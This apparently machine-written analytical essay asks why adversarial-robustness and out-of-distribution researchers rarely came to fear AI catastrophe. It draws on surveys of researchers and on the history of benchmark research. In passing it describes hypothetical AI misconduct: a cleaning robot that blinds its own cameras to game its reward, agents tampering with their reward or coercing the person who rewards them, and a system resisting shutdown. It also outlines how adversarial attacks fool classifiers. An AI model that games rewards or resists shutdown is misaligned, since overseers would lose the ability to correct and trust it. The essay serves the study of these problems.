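# Why adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution research won few converts to concern about AI catastrophe

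## What robustness research is and how it came to be called safety research

Robustness research studies the ways machine learning models fail. These models are programs that engineers fit to examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. The research has two branches. Adversarial robustness research studies how well a model keeps working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Out-of-distribution (OOD) research tries to detect inputs unlike the model's training data, or to build models that perform well on them. Robustness research has produced thousands of papers, which companies, universities and policy institutes often classify as "AI safety".

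People who fear an AI catastrophe also call their own work safety research. They use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Few robustness researchers are publicly known for worrying about this risk. That is a little surprising, since people who spend their careers showing how easily models break might be expected to fear what far more capable models could do. Part of the explanation is where adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution research came from, and how late people began calling them safety research.

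### Inputs that someone has altered

Most work in machine learning has assumed that training and test examples come independently from the same source, an assumption Goodfellow (2018) set out in a lecture on attacks against neural networks. A good test score under that assumption is weak evidence of how a model will perform when its inputs come from an opponent or from a source its developers never sampled. Robustness researchers study what happens when the assumption fails in either of these ways.

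Spam filtering is an everyday example of a model facing an opponent. A filter learns which words are common in junk mail. The spammer then misspells those words and adds words typical of legitimate mail, which fools the filter but leaves the advertisement readable. The result is an adversarial example, an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". The intent matters as much as the small size, because a random misprint rarely defeats a filter.

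The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. They took an image $x$ that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give the altered image that label. Formally, they minimised $\|r\|_2$, the overall size of the change, subject to $f(x+r)=l$, where $f$ is the classifier and $x+r$ must still be a valid image. This is hard to solve exactly, so they used a numerical search for approximate answers, which succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. In one set of pictures, made to fool a leading classifier of the day, the altered images looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled them all "ostrich".

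Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to a standard set of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Many of the deliberately altered digits also fooled other networks, so the weakness was not limited to one network. The second network's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

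According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), Szegedy's group wanted to learn which features of an image a network relies on, not to attack it. They expected that changing the network's label for an image would take visible changes to the object or its background. Biggio's own group, at the University of Cagliari, independently arrived at much the same technique while studying how criminals might slip spam and malicious software past detectors.

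Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct the field's history. More than 150 papers on the subject had appeared within two years, and a growing number of them dated the field to 2014, when the image results drew wide attention. Biggio and Roli traced it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful edits to an email could trick the spam filters of the time. Spammers were also evading filters for profit. In 2005 they began hiding their text inside pictures. Filter designers responded by extracting text from images, and spammers then covered the pictures with noise.

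The field also took from computer security the practice of writing down a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see, change and aim for. One spammer may know only which test messages get through, while another has a full copy of the filter. Such differences can reverse a result. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 detector for malicious PDF files that let through only 0.025% of the attacks its designers tried, but they had aimed those attacks at a simpler kind of classifier. Biggio's group then worked out how to attack the more complex kind by following the slope of the classifier's output. When the detector's designers used this method, they found that detectors of this type were vulnerable. This background trains researchers to picture an adversary with ordinary motives and limited tools, not a machine that escapes human control.

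### Inputs from a changed world

Models also fail when nobody is trying to break them. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an everyday example in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet surroundings does very well on similar recordings and terribly on accented or noisy ones. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

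Amodei's best-known paper on the subject, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), set two goals for a model facing such a shift. The model should often perform well on the new data, and its output should show when it is performing badly. If the recogniser receives a recording in broad Glaswegian, one team might try to get the transcript right, while another might be content for the system to report low confidence and pass the recording to a typist. The second team can succeed even if the system cannot transcribe a word of Glaswegian. The paper gave special weight to detection because of silent failures, as when a classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor.

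The tools for both jobs come largely from statistics. A common starting point is to assume that the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and correct answers has not, so that $p_0(y|x)=p^*(y|x)$, where $p_0$ describes the training data, $p^*$ the new data, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct answer. Developers can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples more common in the new setting count for more. Amodei and colleagues pointed to two weaknesses. When the old and new data are far apart, a handful of examples carry most of the weight, which makes the estimates very unstable. Developers also can't check the assumption without correct answers from the new setting, which are usually missing. Amodei and colleagues looked to econometrics for alternatives, since economists had spent decades learning to draw conclusions from models that describe only part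 of a situation.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then testing it on noisy and accented recordings to check, above all, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A test like this becomes a benchmark once researchers agree to use the same data and score to rank methods. Both branches of robustness research came to use benchmarks routinely.

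### How both branches joined the safety heading

Concern about AI catastrophe had developed elsewhere. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces its organised form to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. They made mostly theoretical arguments about what a machine much cleverer than people would do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Experimental work became common only after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the rapid progress of neural networks attracted money and researchers.

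*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, and Amodei told Conn's listeners that it grew out of two bodies of writing. One was a machine learning literature on failures, scattered among largely unconnected specialities. The other was the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which Amodei found thought-provoking but too far from existing systems to guide a researcher. The paper was meant to fall between the two. It describes five ways in which a fictional office-cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only the mess, or shut off its own cameras because its reward depends on seeing no dirt. It might throw out a phone because asking about every object is too slow, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. The fifth problem is distribution shift, in which a robot that learned to clean in one kind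 of building might do damage in another.

That list grouped an old statistical problem with newer concerns. Under the heading of reward problems, the paper also discusses agents that tamper with the source of their own reward, and notes that an agent rewarded by a person might have reason to coerce or harm that person. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that debate about superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully. It does say the problems will probably matter more as AI grows more capable, and it describes its approach as useful against both short-term and long-term risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended the paper on those grounds.

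This engineering-first framing presents AI safety as a set of ordinary, measurable machine learning problems and leaves out catastrophe or only hints at it. It suited the audience of the time. That summer Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI, where researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described their own work in terms of control, transparency and bias. Some critics later objected for a different reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the paper's problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects of them that a classification based on the technical design process misses.

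Adversarial examples had only a small part in the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues mentioned them as one way a robot could exploit a learned reward, and listed attacks on machine learning under "Security", among related topics they did not cover. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), co-written by Ian Goodfellow, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. The post started from the difficulty of making agents far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend, and noted that even simple algorithms already behave in unintended ways. This is a reasonable argument for studying unintended behaviour, but a weaker link to catastrophe, because the post does not argue that a defence for image classifiers would help with such agents.

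Robustness soon became an established category of safety research. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in its introductory series on AI safety and devoted one paper to adversarial examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Dan Hendrycks wrote with Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, listed robustness first among its four problems. By then a researcher could do what was accepted as safety work without having taken a position on extinction.

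### One word, two concerns

Some of the people most worried about extinction saw a problem with this. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, which authors use to explain the work because they are more concrete. They thought some solutions to the smaller problems might carry over to more powerful systems, while others might work today and fail later, leaving a false sense of security.

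Five months later, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) proposed distinguishing three terms. AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, and covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligence. AI alignment means getting a system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what some person or institution wants. AI existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks to humanity on a par with extinction, and is an extreme special case of AI safety. Critch did not think alignment would secure existential safety, because a world full of systems that each serve their own user could still go badly wrong as a whole.

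Critch granted that "AI safety" is a useful label for a coalition but warned against treating it as a synonym for "existential safety", for three reasons. Critch predicted that the double meaning would not last once safety research became popular, and argued that existential safety deserved its own attention, without being confused with the safety of cars, and that ordinary safety deserved support as something people with very different fears could agree on. Usage has largely borne out the prediction. CSET's account describes AI safety as being about systems that operate safely and reliably, and does not mention extinction. Critch also doubted that OOD research does much for existential safety, which Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, disputed.

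With the two meanings separated, the engineering-first framing can succeed in two ways, by winning converts or by building a constituency. A convert is a researcher who came to worry about catastrophic risk after entering the field without that worry. A constituency is a body of researchers who support and carry out safety work, whatever they think of catastrophic risk. A doctoral student who builds software to flag X-rays unlike those in a hospital's training data might take a grant from an AI safety programme, review papers for a safety workshop and sign a letter asking the government to pay for more testing of AI systems. If she also thinks talk of extinction is science fiction, she belongs to the constituency but is not a convert. An officemate who went into machine learning because of Bostrom's book is not a convert either, because the officemate was already worried before entering the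 field.

Claims about converts need evidence of what the same person believed at two different times, from dated statements or repeated surveys. Crediting the framing also requires some reason to think that it, rather than progress in AI itself, changed the person's mind. Claims about a constituency need only evidence of conduct, such as the work people do, the jobs they take and the policies they back. But it is hard to compare that conduct with what would have happened anyway. Firms that run spam filters would pay for robust ones whatever the research was called, so a large number of robustness papers does not by itself show that anyone was recruited by the safety label.

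Readers also can't tell from the papers which researchers are worried about AI catastrophe without asking them. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for an academic readership, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The paper left the subject out for that reason. Other researchers may have done the same, and many more may not have been worried.

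## What surveys show about AI researchers' concern, and what they leave out

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how much they worry about AI, and the answers depend heavily on the question. About half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5% or more when asked for a probability, but about 3% mention existential risk when asked to name their biggest worry. Both figures describe AI researchers in general. The idea that robustness researchers are unusually indifferent to catastrophic risk rests on impressions, because nobody appears to have published a survey comparing them with the rest of machine learning.

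### A probability and a worry

The 5% figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for taking part. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

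| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median was higher among people asked about losing control of AI than among people asked the broader question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents were presumably reporting rough impressions, and the mention of control may have brought a particular story to mind.

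Every respondent also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, for which the example was human extinction. Most of these people still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. That view was held by 68.3% of all respondents, almost half of whom gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%.

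The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a public preprint site, and they analysed 4,260 responses. In all, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted these answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). "Performance", which covers made-up answers and limits in accuracy and robustness, accounted for 4.0%, so robustness itself was a top worry for only a few respondents.

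The 3.4% is a narrow count, since another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. An answer could fall into more than one category, so the three together make up at most 8.4% of answers.

That does not make them indifferent to AI's risks in general. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who classed only 0.2% of the scientists as indifferent, compared with 3.1% of the public. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

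### How one person can give both answers

The two figures are compatible. Suppose a researcher who works on making road-sign classifiers harder to fool takes the AI Impacts survey in October 2023. She has read a few articles about extinction and finds the arguments shaky but can't rule them out, so she answers 5%. The following June, she takes the UCL survey. She thinks faked videos are about 90% likely to mislead voters at her country's next election, so she answers "deepfakes in elections", which the UCL team files under misinformation. She is now among the half who gave at least 5%, but not among the 3% who named existential risk. If everyone in both samples answered as she did, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and UCL's figure for existential risk would be zero.

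Her answers may seem inconsistent if her 5% is taken literally, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than a misled electorate is likely to cause. But the AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, so her 5% may not refer only to deaths. She may also worry most about risks that are near, or that she can do something about. Or she may have meant 5% as "unlikely but possible", in which case it shouldn't be used to calculate expected deaths.

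Grace and colleagues found a similar gap among their respondents. They gave respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

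In the same survey, seventy per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does. This is better evidence of support for safety research than of concern about catastrophe. The definition respondents read listed research on long-term existential risks as just one example, alongside making algorithms easier to interpret for the sake of "safety and robustness", so a researcher who considers extinction a fantasy could easily agree.

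### How far to trust the 5%

Estimates of this kind can change enormously with the wording. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, and her colleagues point to a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in a post titled *FAQ* (2025). She knew of only one study that had found the effect, and argued that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5.

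O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace's defence is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that researchers' answers can refute this even if they are poor forecasts. That seems right, so the 5% is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss extinction, but weak evidence of how likely it is. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that AI researchers seem to express concern about other things more often.

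People who worry about extinction might be more willing to take part in the survey. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed worriers can't explain the overall median.

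People who refused on principle are harder to learn about. Some sceptics, including the senior machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, refused to take the survey. When Grace asked people who had declined the 2024 edition why, only 12 replied. Two of them feared the consequences of such research, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also about 30% less likely than average to respond in 2023, so the survey probably underrepresents senior people.

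The UCL survey has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they emailed. People with strong feelings of any kind about AI may have been more willing to write down a worry.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern

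A third survey suggests that some researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience or publications and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Some 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These shares add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The 78% figure is therefore evidently weak evidence of strong concern.

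Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. A cleaning robot can't clean if someone has switched it off, so a clever enough one would have a reason to prevent that, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. Field's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" the term, but according to the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, so at least 37% had heard of it.

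People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had no clear relation to the view that researchers should be concerned. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Because the sample was so small, they may have produced much of the correlation by themselves.

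Even if the link is real, the causation could run in either direction, because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. Field ran a small test of this by giving respondents one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A single passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the argument to them.

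Mainstream training may matter as well. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical tool with no special connection to safety, were more likely to think that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about. The correlation (0.28) was slightly stronger than the one between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated. Robustness researchers, who mostly train in mainstream machine learning, might lean the same way, but Field didn't ask respondents whether they worked on robustness.

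### The missing comparison

Few robustness researchers are publicly known for fearing extinction, but the same is true of most groups in machine learning. If robustness researchers matched the UCL survey's respondents, 3.4% of them would name existential risk as their greatest worry. That is about seven people in a group of 200, and chance alone could easily make it three or eleven. A handful of worried colleagues is therefore what one would expect among ordinary machine learning researchers. To show that robustness researchers are unusually indifferent, a survey team would have to ask them and people in other specialities, such as translation or recommendation systems, the same question at about the same time.

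Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but used the answers to study the speed of progress. They broke down the extinction estimates only by region, by sector and by how much thought respondents had given the subject. The median estimate was 5% among both academics and people in industry, and 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia. Some robustness researchers took part, including Pin-Yu Chen and Maksym Andriushchenko, who are both known for work on adversarial examples and agreed to be thanked by name. But the published results don't include their individual answers. The team has put anonymised responses online, so a rough comparison of estimates by research area may be possible.

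Newer surveys don't fill the gap. Grace ran another edition in 2024, but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". The journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), published that month, reports the 2023 survey again. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, how likely an AI catastrophe is that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at most things by 2030. The institute's summary doesn't break down the answers by speciality.

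*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to covering robustness specialists. Of its 272 experts, 127 listed "lack of capability or robustness" as an area of expertise. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study covers risks as varied as fraud, discrimination and weapons, so "catastrophic" can't mean only extinction. Nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they don't represent ordinary robustness researchers. People who choose to engage with a danger can judge it very differently from the rest of their profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that, before a Harvard event, its audience put the chance of extinction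 or severe disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the AI Impacts median.

### Seven authors and one statement

Without a proper survey, public statements offer a rough check on a few individuals' views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ten years earlier, Christian Szegedy and six co-authors had written the paper that named adversarial examples. At least two of the seven, Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, signed the statement, publicly treating extinction as a serious danger. That share is far higher than UCL's 3%, but signing is a weaker sign of concern, since a robustness researcher who worries most about deepfakes could also sign.

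A missing signature is weak evidence that a researcher is unconcerned. The Center for AI Safety collected signatures from people who agreed with the statement and didn't count those who disagreed. Some researchers might never have seen it, or might avoid open letters on principle. Others might fear extinction but dislike the comparison with nuclear war, or not want their names beside those of the AI executives who signed. A signature also doesn't show that the signer changed their mind, since they might have been just as worried in 2013.

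The field's founders may also be atypical. By 2023 Sutskever was chief scientist of OpenAI, which he had helped to found, and Goodfellow had worked there before moving to Google DeepMind. Both had spent years close to the most capable AI systems, among colleagues who discussed extinction openly, which most people who write robustness papers have not. Their fame also gave the statement's organisers more reason to want their names. The result also depends on who counts as a founder. Biggio and Roli date the field to work on spam filters in 2004, and the researchers who did that work might have answered differently.

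## Adversarial examples in image classifiers and the incentives of benchmark research

Much of the research that followed the 2013 paper by Szegedy's group concerned the narrow problem of protecting an image classifier from small changes to an image's pixels. Researchers could state the problem in a line of mathematics and score every attempted solution with a single number. One explanation for why few of them came to worry about AI catastrophe is that they could spend a career raising that number without having to think about the subject.

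### The standard problem

Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs that each show something from one of ten categories, such as cats, ships or lorries. Each photograph is 32 pixels square and is stored as a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers in all.

In the standard threat model, the attacker has a complete copy of the classifier and tries to make it give any wrong label. The attacker receives a photograph from the test set and may raise or lower each of its 3,072 numbers by up to 8, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers write this limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change, and dividing by 255 rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1. A cat altered within this limit still looks like a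 cat.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defender's task its standard form. They trained a classifier to do as well as possible on the worst alteration the attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8/255} L(\theta;\ x_i+\delta_i;\ y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training set holds $n$ images, $x_i$ is one of them, and $y_i$ is its correct label. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives an average over all the images. The attacker's change to $x_i$ is $\delta_i$, and the condition under "max" keeps it within the limit. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier, shown the altered image $x_i+\delta_i$, gives the correct label a low probability.

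In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer picks the parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90% for an ordinary photograph of a cat, and 10% after the most damaging permitted change. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.1 for the ordinary photograph and 2.3 for the changed one. Training on the worst case would therefore correct the classifier much more strongly than ordinary training.

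Nobody can check every permitted change to a photograph, because there can be up to $17^{3072}$ of them. Mądry and colleagues approximated the most damaging one by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction that raised the loss, and pulling it back whenever it went past the limit. They then trained the classifier on the altered images instead of the originals, a method called adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier still got 46% of the test images right under their strongest attack. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and published their classifiers so that others could try to break them.

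This approach is attractive because it gives a precise guarantee. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no attack within the limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The guarantee does not cover changes outside the limit, such as turning the picture on its side.

### A score that flattered weak testing

The field's main score is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers can't compute it exactly, so they attack the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly. A better attack might fool it on some of those images, so the estimate can be too high but not too low, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. The people who proposed a defence usually ran the attacks themselves, and those who used weak attacks, through haste or inexperience, could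 report a better score than those who used strong ones.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher then at Google, and various co-authors had shown to be weaker than reported. Two years later, Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, described how he and three colleagues, including Mądry, spent two months breaking thirteen more. Carelessness was only part of the trouble. The designers of several recent defences had tried to invent attacks tailored to their own work and had still missed the ones that succeeded. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of defences that come with mathematical certificates, describes a general pattern in which each defence answers particular attacks and an attacker needs only one route that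 it leaves open.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed unreliable evaluations on the lack of a test that worked without adjustment for each new defence. They built one, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. They tried it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers at recent leading conferences. A version that needed slightly more computation gave a lower score than the original paper had reported in every case but one, and the score was more than 10% lower for 13 classifiers. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

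Later that year, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) turned the test into a public ranking. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. The RobustBench team re-tested each classifier independently of its designers, published the score, and invited outsiders to lower it with better attacks. They also barred three kinds of classifier, including any that behave randomly, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. They admitted that this could bias the ranking but decided that a reliable score mattered more than an open competition. This was sensible, given how many bad scores the field had published, but it also excluded ideas that the standard test couldn't measure.

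### Ten years and nine thousand papers

In 2024 Carlini gave a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, at an Alignment Workshop, a meeting for researchers who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He offered the history of adversarial machine learning as a warning, because its researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem.

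Carlini's example was a defence that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly, and the test its designers supplied suggested that attacks did not reduce its accuracy at all. When Carlini re-tested it, its accuracy under attack was about 5%. This was alarming because defences for image classifiers are unusually easy to check. Carlini said that two days were enough to tell whether one worked, and that nobody knew how to do the same for a language model.

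To avoid judging the field by its worst papers, Carlini also plotted the best CIFAR-10 score over time. It rose steadily until 2020, and at that rate would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but it levelled off instead. Carlini thought the threat model might be too hard, since it gives the attacker complete access to the classifier and control over every pixel.

Progress in the published scores slowed after 2021, though "plateau" is a little strong. The best result rose from 46% in 2017 to 66.56% in March 2021, or about five and a half points a year. The top entry in a copy of the table that Carlini later posted, dated 2023, scored 71.07%, and a 2024 classifier reached 75.28%, which puts the gain since 2021 at less than three points a year. The 2017 figure came from a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the early progress was probably faster than these numbers suggest and the slowdown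 sharper. Some of the later gain came simply from more data, as the 2023 leader had trained on 50 million extra synthetic images.

The 2024 classifier was still first in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 98 entries in the main CIFAR-10 ranking. The classifier labels 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker alters them within the allowed limit. No entry in any of RobustBench's rankings is newer than 2024. Researchers may have stopped trying to beat the record, or the site's maintainers may have stopped adding entries.

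Rando, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the field now mostly studies large language models, and argued that its situation there is even worse. Papers on adversarial examples kept appearing. Carlini's public list of them had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

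### What the field rewards

Researchers spent many thousands of person-years on adversarial examples, and progress was slow. Carlini told the workshop that the problem posed no real threat in itself, since nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, the label a classifier gave to an altered photograph of a tabby with 99% confidence. In 2022 Hendrycks, who had worked on robustness for years, and a co-author described how machine learning research operates, for readers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. Their description shows how so much work could go into such a problem without anyone behaving foolishly.

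On this account, researchers make little headway on a problem until someone finds a way to measure it. A good metric lets them compare otherwise unrelated methods and detect improvements too small to notice by eye. They distrust scores that depend on human judgement because those are slow, expensive and noisy. A danger that nobody can measure therefore tends to attract little work, however serious it might be.

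Once a score exists, researchers can publish small gains on it. Hendrycks and a co-author estimated that a paper advances a given problem only once every six months to three years. In the meantime, conferences accept many other papers because they raise one number, sometimes at the expense of another that gets less attention. Bunzel found a similar pattern in robustness papers. The 186 defended classifiers in four RobustBench rankings were on average 8 to 29 points less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended ones, depending on the ranking, but the papers that introduced them rarely mentioned the gap. Bunzel did not suspect dishonesty. Robustness researchers write for one another and compare each new defence with the last one.

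Funding narrows the choice further, because doctoral students usually work on whatever their adviser has a grant for. The grants come mostly from government agencies, some of which allow little flexibility. A student at a leading American university typically leads only two papers at top conferences in five or six years, so changing subject halfway through can be a serious setback. Image classification particularly appeals to universities because a clever idea can still improve results there, while progress on language has depended more on computing power that universities can't afford.

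Incentives may also affect what researchers believe about their own work. Hendrycks and his co-author thought that specialists have an incentive to expect their problem to need many more years of research, because otherwise they would have to find a new one. They also thought that people who make AI more capable have an incentive to dismiss catastrophic risk, because taking it seriously would mean feeling guilty or changing jobs. Both claims are plausible, but they are the impressions of people who wanted more researchers to worry.

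To see how these pressures combine, suppose a student joins a robustness laboratory in 2019. She works on image classifiers because her adviser's grant pays for that. After eighteen months, she has a training method that raises accuracy under attack by 1.5 percentage points. Reviewers ask whether she tested it with AutoAttack, whether extra data explains the gain, and how it compares with the top-ranked method. She answers them, the conference accepts the paper, and she starts looking for another gain in accuracy.

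Nobody had reason to ask the student who would attack a classifier like this, or whether her method would still help if the model were far more capable. No reviewer considered what would happen if companies deployed such models widely before the problem was solved. Her threat model contains only an attacker, a classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the question of whether the model itself might be dangerous could not arise. She may think about these questions in her own time, but her conclusions will not change her paper, her grant or her thesis.

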